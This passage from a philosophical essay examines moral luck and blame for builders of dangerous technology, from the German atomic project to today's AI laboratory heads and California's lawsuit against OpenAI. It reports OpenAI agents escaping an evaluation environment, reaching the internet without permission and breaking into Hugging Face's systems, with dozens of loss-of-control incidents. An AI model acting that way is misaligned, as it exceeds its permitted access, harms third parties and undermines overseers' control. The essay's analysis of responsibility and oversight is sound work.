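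The German project was also poorly organised. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, lists low priority, weak coordination, infighting and Allied attacks among the causes of its failure. At Farm Hall, the physicist Horst Korsching said cooperation on the American scale would have been impossible in Germany, where each man said the others were unimportant.

Walker argued in 1989 that German officials and scientists believed nobody could finish a bomb in time for a war they expected to win quickly, and that the scientists did not conspire to withhold one. Dahn reports that most historians took the recordings to confirm this. The journalist Thomas Powers disagrees and maintains that Heisenberg deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler. Edward Teller, according to the Academy of Achievement, also gave "Heisenberg's reluctance" part of the credit for Germany not building one. At the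 other extreme, the historian Paul Lawrence Rose put Heisenberg on a moral level with the worst Nazis. Dahn warns that everyone has found support for their own view in the recordings, of which only partial transcripts survive, mostly in English translation.

### Whether failing to build a bomb earns credit

Walker agrees with Popp and colleagues about the outcome but not about whether the German scientists tried. Walker says the answer depends on what "try" means. In his view, the scientists never made the huge industrial effort a bomb required, but they worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists did not work that hard, since none of them even did the theoretical work that Frisch and Peierls had finished in days.

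The answer determines which kind of luck the scientists had. If they tried to make a bomb for Hitler and failed for lack of uranium and heavy water, they had good luck in results, like Hartman's assassin whose bullet hits a passing bird. They would deserve no credit for the failure, and anyone who thinks results don't affect blame should blame them as much as if they had succeeded. If Popp and colleagues are right, the scientists' luck was mainly in their circumstances. The army never asked Heisenberg to design a bomb, and he believed, correctly, that Germany could not make a uranium bomb during the war. So he never had to choose between giving Hitler a usable weapon and refusing.

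We don't know whether Heisenberg would have chosen to build the bomb. Michael Zimmerman would say that if Heisenberg would freely have built it, he is as blameworthy as if he had. Most philosophers would not go that far, but Heisenberg still can't claim credit for not building it, because he never faced the choice and might have built it if he had.

To deserve credit, a German physicist would have had to hold something back for a good reason, and a few may have done so. Popp and colleagues describe how Heisenberg, with Weizsäcker's help, blocked a plan to move a cyclotron from occupied Copenhagen to Germany, where physicists could have used it to study plutonium. Wolfgang Gentner kept the German uranium researchers away from a cyclotron in Paris. If these men meant to keep a bomb from Hitler, they deserve credit for that, even though Germany would almost certainly have failed anyway. If Heisenberg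 only wanted to protect a friend's laboratory, he deserves credit for that instead. Popp and colleagues wonder whether German physicists avoided bomb theory to distance themselves from a brutal regime, and conclude that "we will never know".

Jungk's claim that the Germans were morally superior doesn't follow from the fact that the Americans built the bomb and the Germans did not. The Allied physicists made a weapon that killed many thousands of people, but they started work on it so that Hitler wouldn't be the only one to have it. Heisenberg and his colleagues killed nobody with an atomic bomb, but their research for Hitler's army might have helped to produce one.

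### Races against a rival who may not be racing

Belfield wrote about Einstein and Szilard mainly as a warning to people who work on AI. His other main example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviets had four, while the United States had about forty. Belfield fears that AI researchers will similarly convince themselves that a rival, most likely China, is about to overtake them, and will speed up a dangerous technology for no reason.

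He advises them to be highly confident that a rival is racing before joining a race. One sign he suggests watching for is that leading researchers have stopped publishing. That sign would have worked in the 1940s, because American journals published their last wartime article on fission in June 1940, while German physicists continued to publish.

Readers objected that Belfield had chosen two cases that suited his argument. He conceded that he hadn't shown such mistakes to be typical. His essay mentions one mistake in the other direction, an American estimate that the Soviets would need ten years to build an atomic bomb, when they needed four.

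His rule also conflicts with his own verdict on the atomic scientists. In August 1939 nobody outside Germany could have been highly confident that the Germans were racing to build a bomb, so the rule would have forbidden a project that he thinks the scientists were arguably right to begin. A better rule would let people start out of a reasonable fear, but require them to keep checking whether it is true and to reconsider if it proves false. One of Belfield's readers made a similar point, writing that the tragedy was the decision to continue after the German programme had ended, rather than Einstein's letter.

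## From Hinton to today's laboratory heads: what builders knew and how each outcome would judge them

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. He now warns that AI could take over from people, and interviewers often ask whether he regrets his part in creating it. *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025) reports that in December 2025 he distinguished two kinds of regret. One, which he called guilty regret, is what people feel when they did something they knew at the time was wrong. He said he has none, because he had expected AI to be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks". He does regret "a bit" that AI is coming so fast that people may not have time to work out how to coexist with it, but he said he would do the same thing again with the knowledge he had then. CKPG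 Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports much the same answer from a year earlier.

In November 2026 Hinton went further and said that humans might turn out to have been better off never developing AI (Booth 2026, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*). If so, his research was a mistake in light of the facts, though he can still defend it in light of the evidence he had, much as Einstein defended his letter to Roosevelt.

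Hinton's second kind of regret resembles agent-regret, since neither involves fault, but it seems weaker. Williams's lorry driver regrets that he himself ran over a child. Hinton mostly regrets the speed of AI progress, which someone who had never worked on neural networks could regret just as much. He also plays down his own part by saying that without him things "might have been delayed a week or two". The lorry driver can't comfort himself that way, because no other lorry was about to hit the child.

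One of Hinton's regrets is more personal. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he says he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off, and wishes he had thought sooner about what would happen when it came. Nothing prevented him from doing so, and if he should have, he has a fault to regret after all.

### When not knowing is a fault

Ignorance is culpable when a person is to blame for it. Holly Smith's 1983 paper *Culpable Ignorance* describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know that the treatment is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith separates his failure to read the journal from the later treatment, in which he unknowingly does harm. We can blame him for his ignorance because the information was available and he had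 good reason to look for it.

Hinton had a warning available throughout his career. He points out that Alan Turing implied in the early 1950s that people would be finished once machines became smarter than them. In a 1951 lecture, Turing did say that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

It is less clear that Hinton had good reason to worry about this in the 1980s. He recalls that most AI researchers thought neural networks hopeless, and that journals refused to publish papers about them. Anyone who wanted to study the dangers of a superhuman network had nothing remotely like one to examine. But Hinton didn't share his colleagues' doubts, and someone who is sure that a technology will work has more reason than a sceptic to ask what will happen when it does.

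Hinton's excuse is weaker for his years at Google, from 2013 to 2023. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out the danger at length in 2014. In 2015 Raffi Khatchadourian reported in *The New Yorker* that Hinton had told Bostrom he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

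So by 2015 Hinton had at least some awareness of the risks. His better excuse is that he got the date wrong. He told Bostrom he didn't expect superintelligence before 2070, and many experts then made similar forecasts. A reasonable forecast that turns out wrong excuses a good deal, but not everything, because governments don't need superintelligence to terrorise people.

Even if Hinton's ignorance was partly his own fault, we would still have to decide how much to blame him for it. A second doctor might have skipped the same journal but never had to treat a premature baby. Some people will say that both doctors deserve blame only for not reading, and others that the first deserves more because a child lost her sight. People disagree about the two negligent drivers in the same way. If results don't affect blame, Hinton has to answer for not having thought harder, and he is equally to blame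 whether AI cures cancer or kills everyone.

### The laboratory heads and their warnings

The people who run the leading laboratories today can't plead ignorance. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25%. That May, both men and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the risk of extinction from AI. Häggström cites these statements to show that ignorance of the danger doesn't explain the heads' behaviour. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, called for a moratorium on developing advanced AI and launched his own model, Grok, only months later, according to *Artificially incautious*, a 2025 briefing in *The Economist*.

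Laboratory heads have kept warning about AI. In January 2026, Amodei published a long warning about imminent risks, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. According to a report linked in Kennedy (2026), *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, he called for a slowdown in AI development that September, and Musk and Altman backed him.

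Häggström suggests four reasons why they build it anyway. They think that somebody else will if they don't, they think it matters for humanity that their own company gets there first, they are confident that they can handle the technology, and they face commercial pressure. He illustrates the first reason with Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". He finds the second in the companies' history. DeepMind set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, but OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Häggström adds that explaining behaviour doesn't automatically excuse it.

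### "Grim cosmic dice"

Amodei gave a fuller justification on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a sequel to his September essay. Amodei writes that he entered the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up the search for treatments, including for diseases that had affected his family, but soon saw that it also brought serious risks. He disagreed with people who imagined building AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the risk through how they train, test and restrain their models. He believes the right choices can make it very small.

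If Amodei is right, a catastrophe would depend more on the builders' choices and less on luck, so they would have less of an excuse for it. But luck would still play a part, since he admits that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. Suppose that good choices lower the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 1%. Of 100 laboratories that made those choices, about one would still cause a catastrophe, even though it had acted no differently from the other 99.

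Others doubt that Amodei can make a good outcome so likely. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

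Amodei also defends Anthropic's attempt to start what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because recruits, customers and journalists reward companies that have them. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Still, he writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy".

Amodei may mean that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, as his next sentence suggests. That would be evidence about the company's choices, which critics can check. If he means instead that six years have passed without a catastrophe, the record proves much less, because most reckless companies would have avoided one too.

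In the same essay, Amodei announced a decision that is evidence about choices. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and he calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is much shorter than the years Lifland thinks necessary, but Anthropic can take credit for it now, however the next model turns out.

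Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states might build AI first, and that careful companies can make AI safe. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever changed its mind about the last point. Feynman's failure to reconsider at Los Alamos is a reason for caution about this promise, since a chief executive with investors and rivals has more reasons than Feynman had to avoid asking whether to stop. The promise is more credible if outsiders can tell what evidence would change Amodei's mind and whether he has seen it.

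### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, twelve days before Amodei's essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company courted investors and the public with "safety branding" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and they conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". On 19 November, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its first public sale of shares. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed the statement, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*.

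The signers make two separate accusations, recklessness and dishonesty. A company could be guilty of either without the other, and neither accusation depends on how AI turns out. R. Jay Wallace, who argued against Schlick that blame should look backward, is among the moral philosophers who signed. He can consistently blame a company before any catastrophe, because he is blaming it for choices it has already made.

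Some of the signers have built AI themselves. Constantin (2026) mentions in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, signed. Anthropic's defenders may question whether people in the industry have the standing to accuse it of racing, but their standing wouldn't change what the company deserves.

The signers use Anthropic's warnings against it, which is more troubling. If warning about a danger makes a builder more blameworthy, other laboratory heads would do better to keep quiet. According to Kennedy, Hinton, by contrast, is pleased that Anthropic warns about its own technology.

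The warnings are now so public that a laboratory head who never mentions the danger either knows about it and says nothing or is culpably ignorant, having failed to find out what anyone in the industry could learn in an afternoon. Amodei's openness proves that he knew of the danger, but a silent head is no better placed, because hardly any builder could now persuade us that they didn't know.

### Four outcomes

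A laboratory that takes a risk may be careful or careless, and the result may be good or bad. A laboratory counts as careful here if it did everything a reasonable judge could ask of it on the evidence it had, including waiting if the evidence called for that. The table shows how Anscombe, Williams, people who think results affect blame, and people who think they don't would judge the laboratory's leaders in each case.

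| Outcome | Results don't affect blame | Results affect blame | Anscombe | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, through care | No blame | No blame, and perhaps extra praise | Nothing to answer for | Success may justify the gamble |
| Good, through luck | Full blame for the risk | Some blame for the risk | Blame for the risk, no credit for the benefits | Success may justify the gamble |
| Bad, despite care | No blame | Usually no blame | Not responsible for the deaths | Unjustified if the project itself failed |
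| Bad, through carelessness | The same blame as the lucky laboratory | Much more blame than the lucky laboratory | Responsible for all the deaths | Unjustified if the project itself failed |

Nearly everyone would acquit laboratory leaders who were careful but whose model caused a disaster. Nagel's formula multiplies fault by harm, so leaders who were not at fault deserve no blame. But Nagel might hesitate to acquit them. He thought the American founders would have had to blame themselves for a bloody defeat, even though their attempt was noble, and the laboratory leaders also chose to put other people in danger.

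The sharpest disagreement is about careless leaders who get lucky. In the benign future they are rich and admired. Someone who thinks results don't affect blame has to say that they deserve as much blame as if they had caused a catastrophe. Anscombe would give them no credit for the cures their model finds. Those who think results matter can blame them less, but still have to blame them for something, unless they agree with Nagel that success can sometimes turn blame into praise.

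Williams judges gambles without considering how carefully the gambler acted, which looks like a serious defect when the gamble endangers other people. He partly remedies this with the example of a trustee who gambles with children's money and can't be excused by success. A laboratory likewise stakes the lives of people who never agreed to it. If we accept Williams's example, success may not justify either of the laboratories whose gambles turn out well.

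For Williams, whether a failure counts against a project depends on whether its cause lies inside or outside the project. If a model acts against its developers because their training gave it the wrong goals, the failure is intrinsic, since the project's purpose was to make a safe model. If a war cuts off the supply of chips and the laboratory closes, the failure is extrinsic, like an injury that stops Gauguin from painting. The laboratory's leaders would never find out whether they could have succeeded.

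Other failures are harder to classify. If thieves stole a model and used it to kill people, the cause would be external, but Amodei delayed his next model partly to protect it from thieves, so keeping it secure is part of what he set out to do. If a rival's model caused the catastrophe, the failure would be extrinsic for most laboratories. Anthropic, however, aims to reduce the risk from the whole industry by setting an example. If its rivals copy its speed but ignore its precautions, its project will have failed from within, much as Anna Karenina's would have if Vronsky had killed himself.

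Success can also come from outside the laboratory. A careless laboratory's model might do no harm only because other people had built good defences against it. This would be like Gauguin succeeding with mediocre paintings because an eccentric critic made them seem meaningful, and it is hard to see how such success could justify the laboratory.

The table doesn't show which row a real laboratory belongs in. Amodei thinks a company can build powerful AI carefully enough. Häggström argues that no laboratory can now give any meaningful guarantee that its models won't one day kill everyone, and that continuing to build them is therefore impermissible. If he is right, no laboratory that carries on is careful in the sense used here, however many tests it runs, and any good outcome would be due to luck.

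### "Someone else would have built it"

Hinton said he doesn't feel very guilty, partly because others would soon have done the same work. He also rejects the idea that one person created AI, which he calls the kind of story the media love. He is probably right that he brought AI forward only a little, but even a small speedup can matter a great deal when the stakes are this high.

A change of "a week or two" in when AI arrives isn't obviously small. Suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. An extra week would then lower it by about 0.02 points, which means about 1.5 million fewer expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The one-point figure is invented, and the calculation ignores the benefits of getting AI sooner. About 1.2 million people die every week, so an AI that cured most diseases could save a similar number by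 arriving a week early. Hinton could not have known which effect would be larger.

People may also be responsible for a result even if someone else would have brought it about. If Bullseye, an assassin, had turned down her contract, another assassin might have taken it and killed the same man on the same day. Her choice would then have made almost no difference to how long he lived, but she still killed him. In the same way, the people who build a catastrophic model are responsible for what it does even if a rival was a month behind.

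The defence that someone else would have done the work also tells us little about blame for the choice unless the person chose for that reason. Hinton went into AI because he wanted to understand the brain and expected the technology to do good. He was replaceable all along, but this played no part in his decision. It may be a reason for him to feel less regret now, but his excuse for the decision itself has to come from what he knew when he made it.

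Today's laboratory heads offer replaceability as a reason. Williams discussed a similar case in 1973, several years before he wrote about Gauguin. George, an unemployed chemist with a young family, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and get more done. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this was too quick, because it treats George's convictions as one more item to add up and ignores each person's special responsibility for what he himself does.

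Anyone who agrees with Williams can refuse to build dangerous AI even if a worse person will build it instead. But Williams's example doesn't show that George would be wicked to accept the job. If he took it to slow the work down and succeeded, many people would admire him. They would admire him much less if he turned out to be the best chemist in the laboratory and put its work a year ahead.

Anthropic's leaders are in George's position, except that they have founded their own laboratory. Amodei claims that the company can reduce the overall risk from AI below what it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. This is a better defence than saying someone else would have done it, because it gives a reason to prefer Anthropic to another developer. But the claim is very hard to verify, because Anthropic may have made its rivals more careful and also made them hurry, and nobody can observe a world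 without Anthropic to find out which effect was larger.

The defence weakens when everyone uses it. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each distrusted a laboratory that already existed, and each added another competitor to the race. If every laboratory can excuse itself by pointing to the others, nobody is to blame for a race that all of them are running. Häggström compares this to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A laboratory head who really is trapped in such a race has some excuse for not stopping alone, but only if they try to get everyone to stop or slow down together. Amodei, Altman and Musk have at least said they favour slowing down, and we can judge them partly by how hard they work for it.

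### Blame among thousands of employees

An ordinary engineer at a large laboratory is far easier to replace than its chief executive. Suppose the laboratory employs 5,000 people and its model kills all eight billion people on Earth. Even if blame could be divided equally among the employees, each would be responsible for 1.6 million deaths.

Doing wrong with others doesn't seem to reduce a person's blame. If two people plan and commit a murder together, we don't think each is half as guilty as a lone murderer. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law who signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, argued in his 2000 book *Complicity* that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, whatever difference they make. One of his main examples is the firebombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference.

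Kutz's principle explains why an employee can't escape all blame by being one of thousands, but not how much blame each employee deserves. An engineer who speeds up training, a researcher who tries to make the model safe and a cook in the canteen all help the laboratory to work, but they have different aims and know different things. William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, preparing for the possibility that the company would succeed in building AI smarter than people. He writes that he sometimes dreamed about what would have happened if he had been a nuclear physicist. Someone in his position may make the model safer and also make the company more ready to release it.

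Employees' knowledge of the risks can count for or against them. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". By his account, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks well but are racing to get there first because they think no rival would be as responsible. If Coxon is right, the average Anthropic employee takes the risk more knowingly than the average OpenAI employee, but it isn't obvious who is more to blame. The OpenAI employee's ignorance is probably culpable, since the warnings come from the head of the company, and the Anthropic employee at least has a reason that deserves an answer.

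### Condemning the builders now

Häggström's case for condemning the builders doesn't depend on the outcome. He imagines a taxi driver who is annoyed at waiting for an opening bridge. The driver asks you and your family whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks, whereas Altman has asked very few, or perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. If the driver jumped without asking, his passengers would still have a right to be furious even if he landed safely.

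Häggström recognises that the taxi analogy has limits. AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, though it could also kill far more people, and nobody can reliably estimate the risk. A laboratory also cannot ask for consent as a taxi driver can, because nobody could ever carry out a large project if each person on Earth had a veto. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He wrote in August 2025 that this had not happened.

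The best argument for withholding judgment is that people disagree about how large the risk is. Häggström puts it well into double-digit percentages. If the evidence supported a figure a thousand times smaller, the builders would look more like the planners of an ambitious vaccine trial than like the taxi driver. Häggström replies that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that they have failed to do so. This seems right, since a trustee who wants to invest children's money in an unfamiliar scheme must first show that it is sound.

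This reply supports condemning the decision to press on, but it is less useful for deciding how much blame each person deserves. Outsiders rarely know what a laboratory head read before a release, or which objections he answered and which he dismissed. They may also disagree about what else he could have done. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that a company can be the best alternative and still be inadequate. Someone could accept this about Anthropic, condemn the race it is in, and still think better of Amodei than of his rivals.

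People also worry that condemnation will backfire. If everyone shuns those who work at AI laboratories, the most conscientious may leave first, and the work will pass to people like George's zealous colleague. Critics reply that polite criticism has not slowed the race. Both arguments are about whether blame would be useful, not what the builders deserve.

The good reasons for withholding judgment are reasons to wait for the laboratories' records, not for the outcome. Amodei has proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to do this. An evaluator who found that Anthropic's leaders had suppressed a warning, or had lost a fortune by acting on one, could properly change her mind about them immediately. She would have very little reason to change it if she learned only that their next model had done no harm.

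## California's suit against OpenAI: how the law treats results

An evaluator inside a laboratory can judge its leaders before anything goes wrong, but courts usually become involved afterwards. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

### What California alleges

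Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had got out.

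Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises the two laws Bonta relies on. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, give up any profits from them and return money it obtained improperly. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

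If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer misled by a false promise. Even so, the court's orders probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying the company has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta says the company has stonewalled him. A week after the filing, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported that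 Bonta had used his newsletter to accuse OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety". By then no court had ruled on either side's claims.

### Whether California would have sued if nothing had happened

Neither of Bonta's claims legally requires a break-in. A company that falsely promises constant oversight misleads its customers even if its agents never escape, and a court can order someone to end a public danger before it injures anyone. But California would almost certainly not have sued without the break-in, because it would not have known about the conduct it alleges.

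Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. Marcus' *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was monitoring the models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

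None of this led any state to act at the time. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, fifteen states demanded an explanation on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama sent a subpoena later that month, and Bonta announced his investigation in September.

This needn't mean that officials think a bad result makes OpenAI more blameworthy, since the break-in also showed them how OpenAI had been running its tests. But if the safeguards are what matter, California should be equally interested in any laboratory with similar safeguards whose agents happened to do no damage. Pusateri's protest about singling out OpenAI is like the complaint of an unlucky driver whose neighbours have also put off their brake checks. The complaint is fair, but the neighbours' neglect doesn't excuse the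 driver's. The protest also doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people, because the truth of that charge doesn't depend on what other laboratories did.

Some plaintiffs have tried to sue over the risk itself. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes one person's request, made before the break-in, that a court pause OpenAI's products in Hawaii until the company adopted better safety measures. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits published the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They rely mainly on the companies' own warnings of catastrophe and ask for an injunction. This suit comes closer than Bonta's to treating lucky and unlucky builders alike, but the complaint still opens with the attack on Hugging Face.

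### "A warning shot"

OpenAI calls the break-in "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Perrigo explains in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that AI safety advocates had long worried about this kind of warning shot, in which an AI escapes its testing environment and does real damage.

A warning shot is fired deliberately and meant to miss, so the phrase doesn't fit this incident well. Nobody at OpenAI intended the incident, and it did limited harm to Hugging Face. The intruders got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face said they affected no other customer-facing models or data. The phrase also implies that OpenAI was among those warned, although OpenAI had designed the test. Muncaster reported in *OpenAI* (2026) that Cris Thomas, who works for the security company Semgrep, objected to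 stories about an AI going rogue. Thomas said that humans, not the AI, had decided "it was safe to keep running after the warning signs started flashing".

People often mistake near misses for successes, so OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a long account of this one and treating it as an alarm. But treating July's break-in as the warning may obscure earlier ones. OpenAI concedes in its report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Hindsight may well make the signals of May and June look clearer than they were, but it can't have affected the two employees' emails, which they wrote before the break-in. If the *Times* report is right, OpenAI's executives had the relevant warning in writing and set it aside to keep to a schedule.

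By publicly calling the event a warning, OpenAI also gave up an excuse that was open to the doctor who hadn't read his journal, who could say he didn't know the treatment was dangerous. After the next escape, neither OpenAI nor any rival that read the announcement can say it didn't know of the danger.

### Attempts, completed crimes and reckless risks

Criminal courts usually punish people more when their crimes succeed. California, for example, generally halves the prison term for an attempt. Legal theorists disagree about whether results should matter, as Lamond describes in *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*. Some would rewrite the criminal code to cover only attempts to cause harm and reckless endangerment, regardless of the results. Others, including Moore and Gardner, think the law is right to count results.

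Lamond examines a compromise by Andrew Simester, who would let the result determine the name of the crime but not the length of the sentence. Murder and attempted murder would then carry the same punishment. This is close to Michael Zimmerman's distinction between scope and degree, applied to sentencing. Simester thinks praise works the same way. If Jane sends Keith roses to cheer him up and the florist delivers them to the wrong house, she deserves as much praise as if she had succeeded. Lamond finds this ambiguous. Jane deserves as much credit for sending the roses as if they had arrived, but it is less clear that she deserves as much as if she had cheered Keith up.

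The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for the states, grades most attempts as seriously as the completed crime. Someone whose match goes out before the warehouse catches fire can therefore receive the same sentence as a successful arsonist. The code makes an exception for the most serious crimes. Under its ordinary sentencing terms, attempted murder carries up to ten years in prison and murder up to life.

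But AI builders are not trying to kill anyone. They are at worst reckless, meaning that they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The code makes it a crime to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt, just as drink-driving laws apply to a drunk driver who meets no pedestrians. But the maximum sentence for reckless endangerment is one year in prison, while if the same recklessness kills someone, the crime is manslaughter and the maximum is ten years. Results therefore matter a great deal under the code when people merely risk harm, although they hardly matter for most people who aim at it.

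Civil courts give results even more weight. To win a claim for negligence, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant's carelessness caused actual damage. The driver with unchecked brakes who gets home safely owes nothing, while the one who kills a child may owe the family a large sum. The usual defence is that the court is deciding who should bear a loss, and the first driver caused none. The court can order the second driver to pay without finding him more blameworthy than the first.

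Hugging Face did suffer a loss, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, chose not to sue. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him saying he saw "no malicious intent". That is presumably true, and it would clear OpenAI of an attempted crime, but not of recklessness or negligence, which don't require malice.

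### Lewis's penal lottery

The philosopher David Lewis was puzzled that courts punish successful criminals more severely than equally wicked ones who fail. In a 1989 paper, *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, he suggested the practice might be a disguised lottery in which chance decides how severely each criminal is punished.

He began with an open lottery. Suppose a court convicts everyone who tries to kill, then makes each of them draw straws for a heavy or a light sentence. To match the punishment to the crime, it could set the odds so that each criminal runs the same risk of the heavy sentence as the victim ran of dying. The court could also skip the straws and give the heavy sentence only if the victim died, since the odds would be exactly the same, and this is roughly what courts do now.

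If two gunmen each have a 40% chance of killing their target, and the sentence is 30 years for a killing and 10 for a miss, each faces an average of 18 years when he fires (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10). One may serve three times as long as the other, but in a sense the court has given both the same punishment, which is the same risk of the longer sentence. Lewis argued that anyone who objects to the existing practice needs to explain what is wrong with such a penal lottery, and that this is harder than it looks, though he didn't insist that the lottery would be just.

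One objection is that a judge who sentences a murderer condemns the killing. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, holds that punishment should communicate to offenders the censure they deserve. A judge who sentenced by lottery would tell the unlucky gunman only that he had lost. If the lottery were the real justification, nobody should mind if the court drew straws separately after the trial and gave 30 years to the man who missed and 10 to the man who killed. Most people would find that outrageous. So Lewis may have found a way to defend the practice, but it is probably not why people support it.

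Lewis's argument shows how a system that waits for results can still impose the same expected penalty on everyone who takes the same risk, as long as those whose risks end in harm are penalized. A builder whose gamble could kill everyone would escape the penalty for that outcome, because nobody would be left to impose it.

### When the defendant cannot pay

Liability stops adding to deterrence once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the company, which happens far short of extinction. Suppose a court values each life at $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use, and a company is worth $200 billion. An accident that killed 20,000 people would bankrupt it, and one that killed two billion would cost its owners no more. If each accident has a one in 1,000 chance, a company that considers only its liability will count each as an expected loss of $200 million. It has no financial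 reason to spend more on preventing the second, although the second would kill 100,000 times as many people.

Insurance normally helps with this problem, because an insurer has a large fund and can charge careless customers more in advance. But the nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. After the largest disasters, there might also be no functioning court to hear the claim.

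### Weil's proposal

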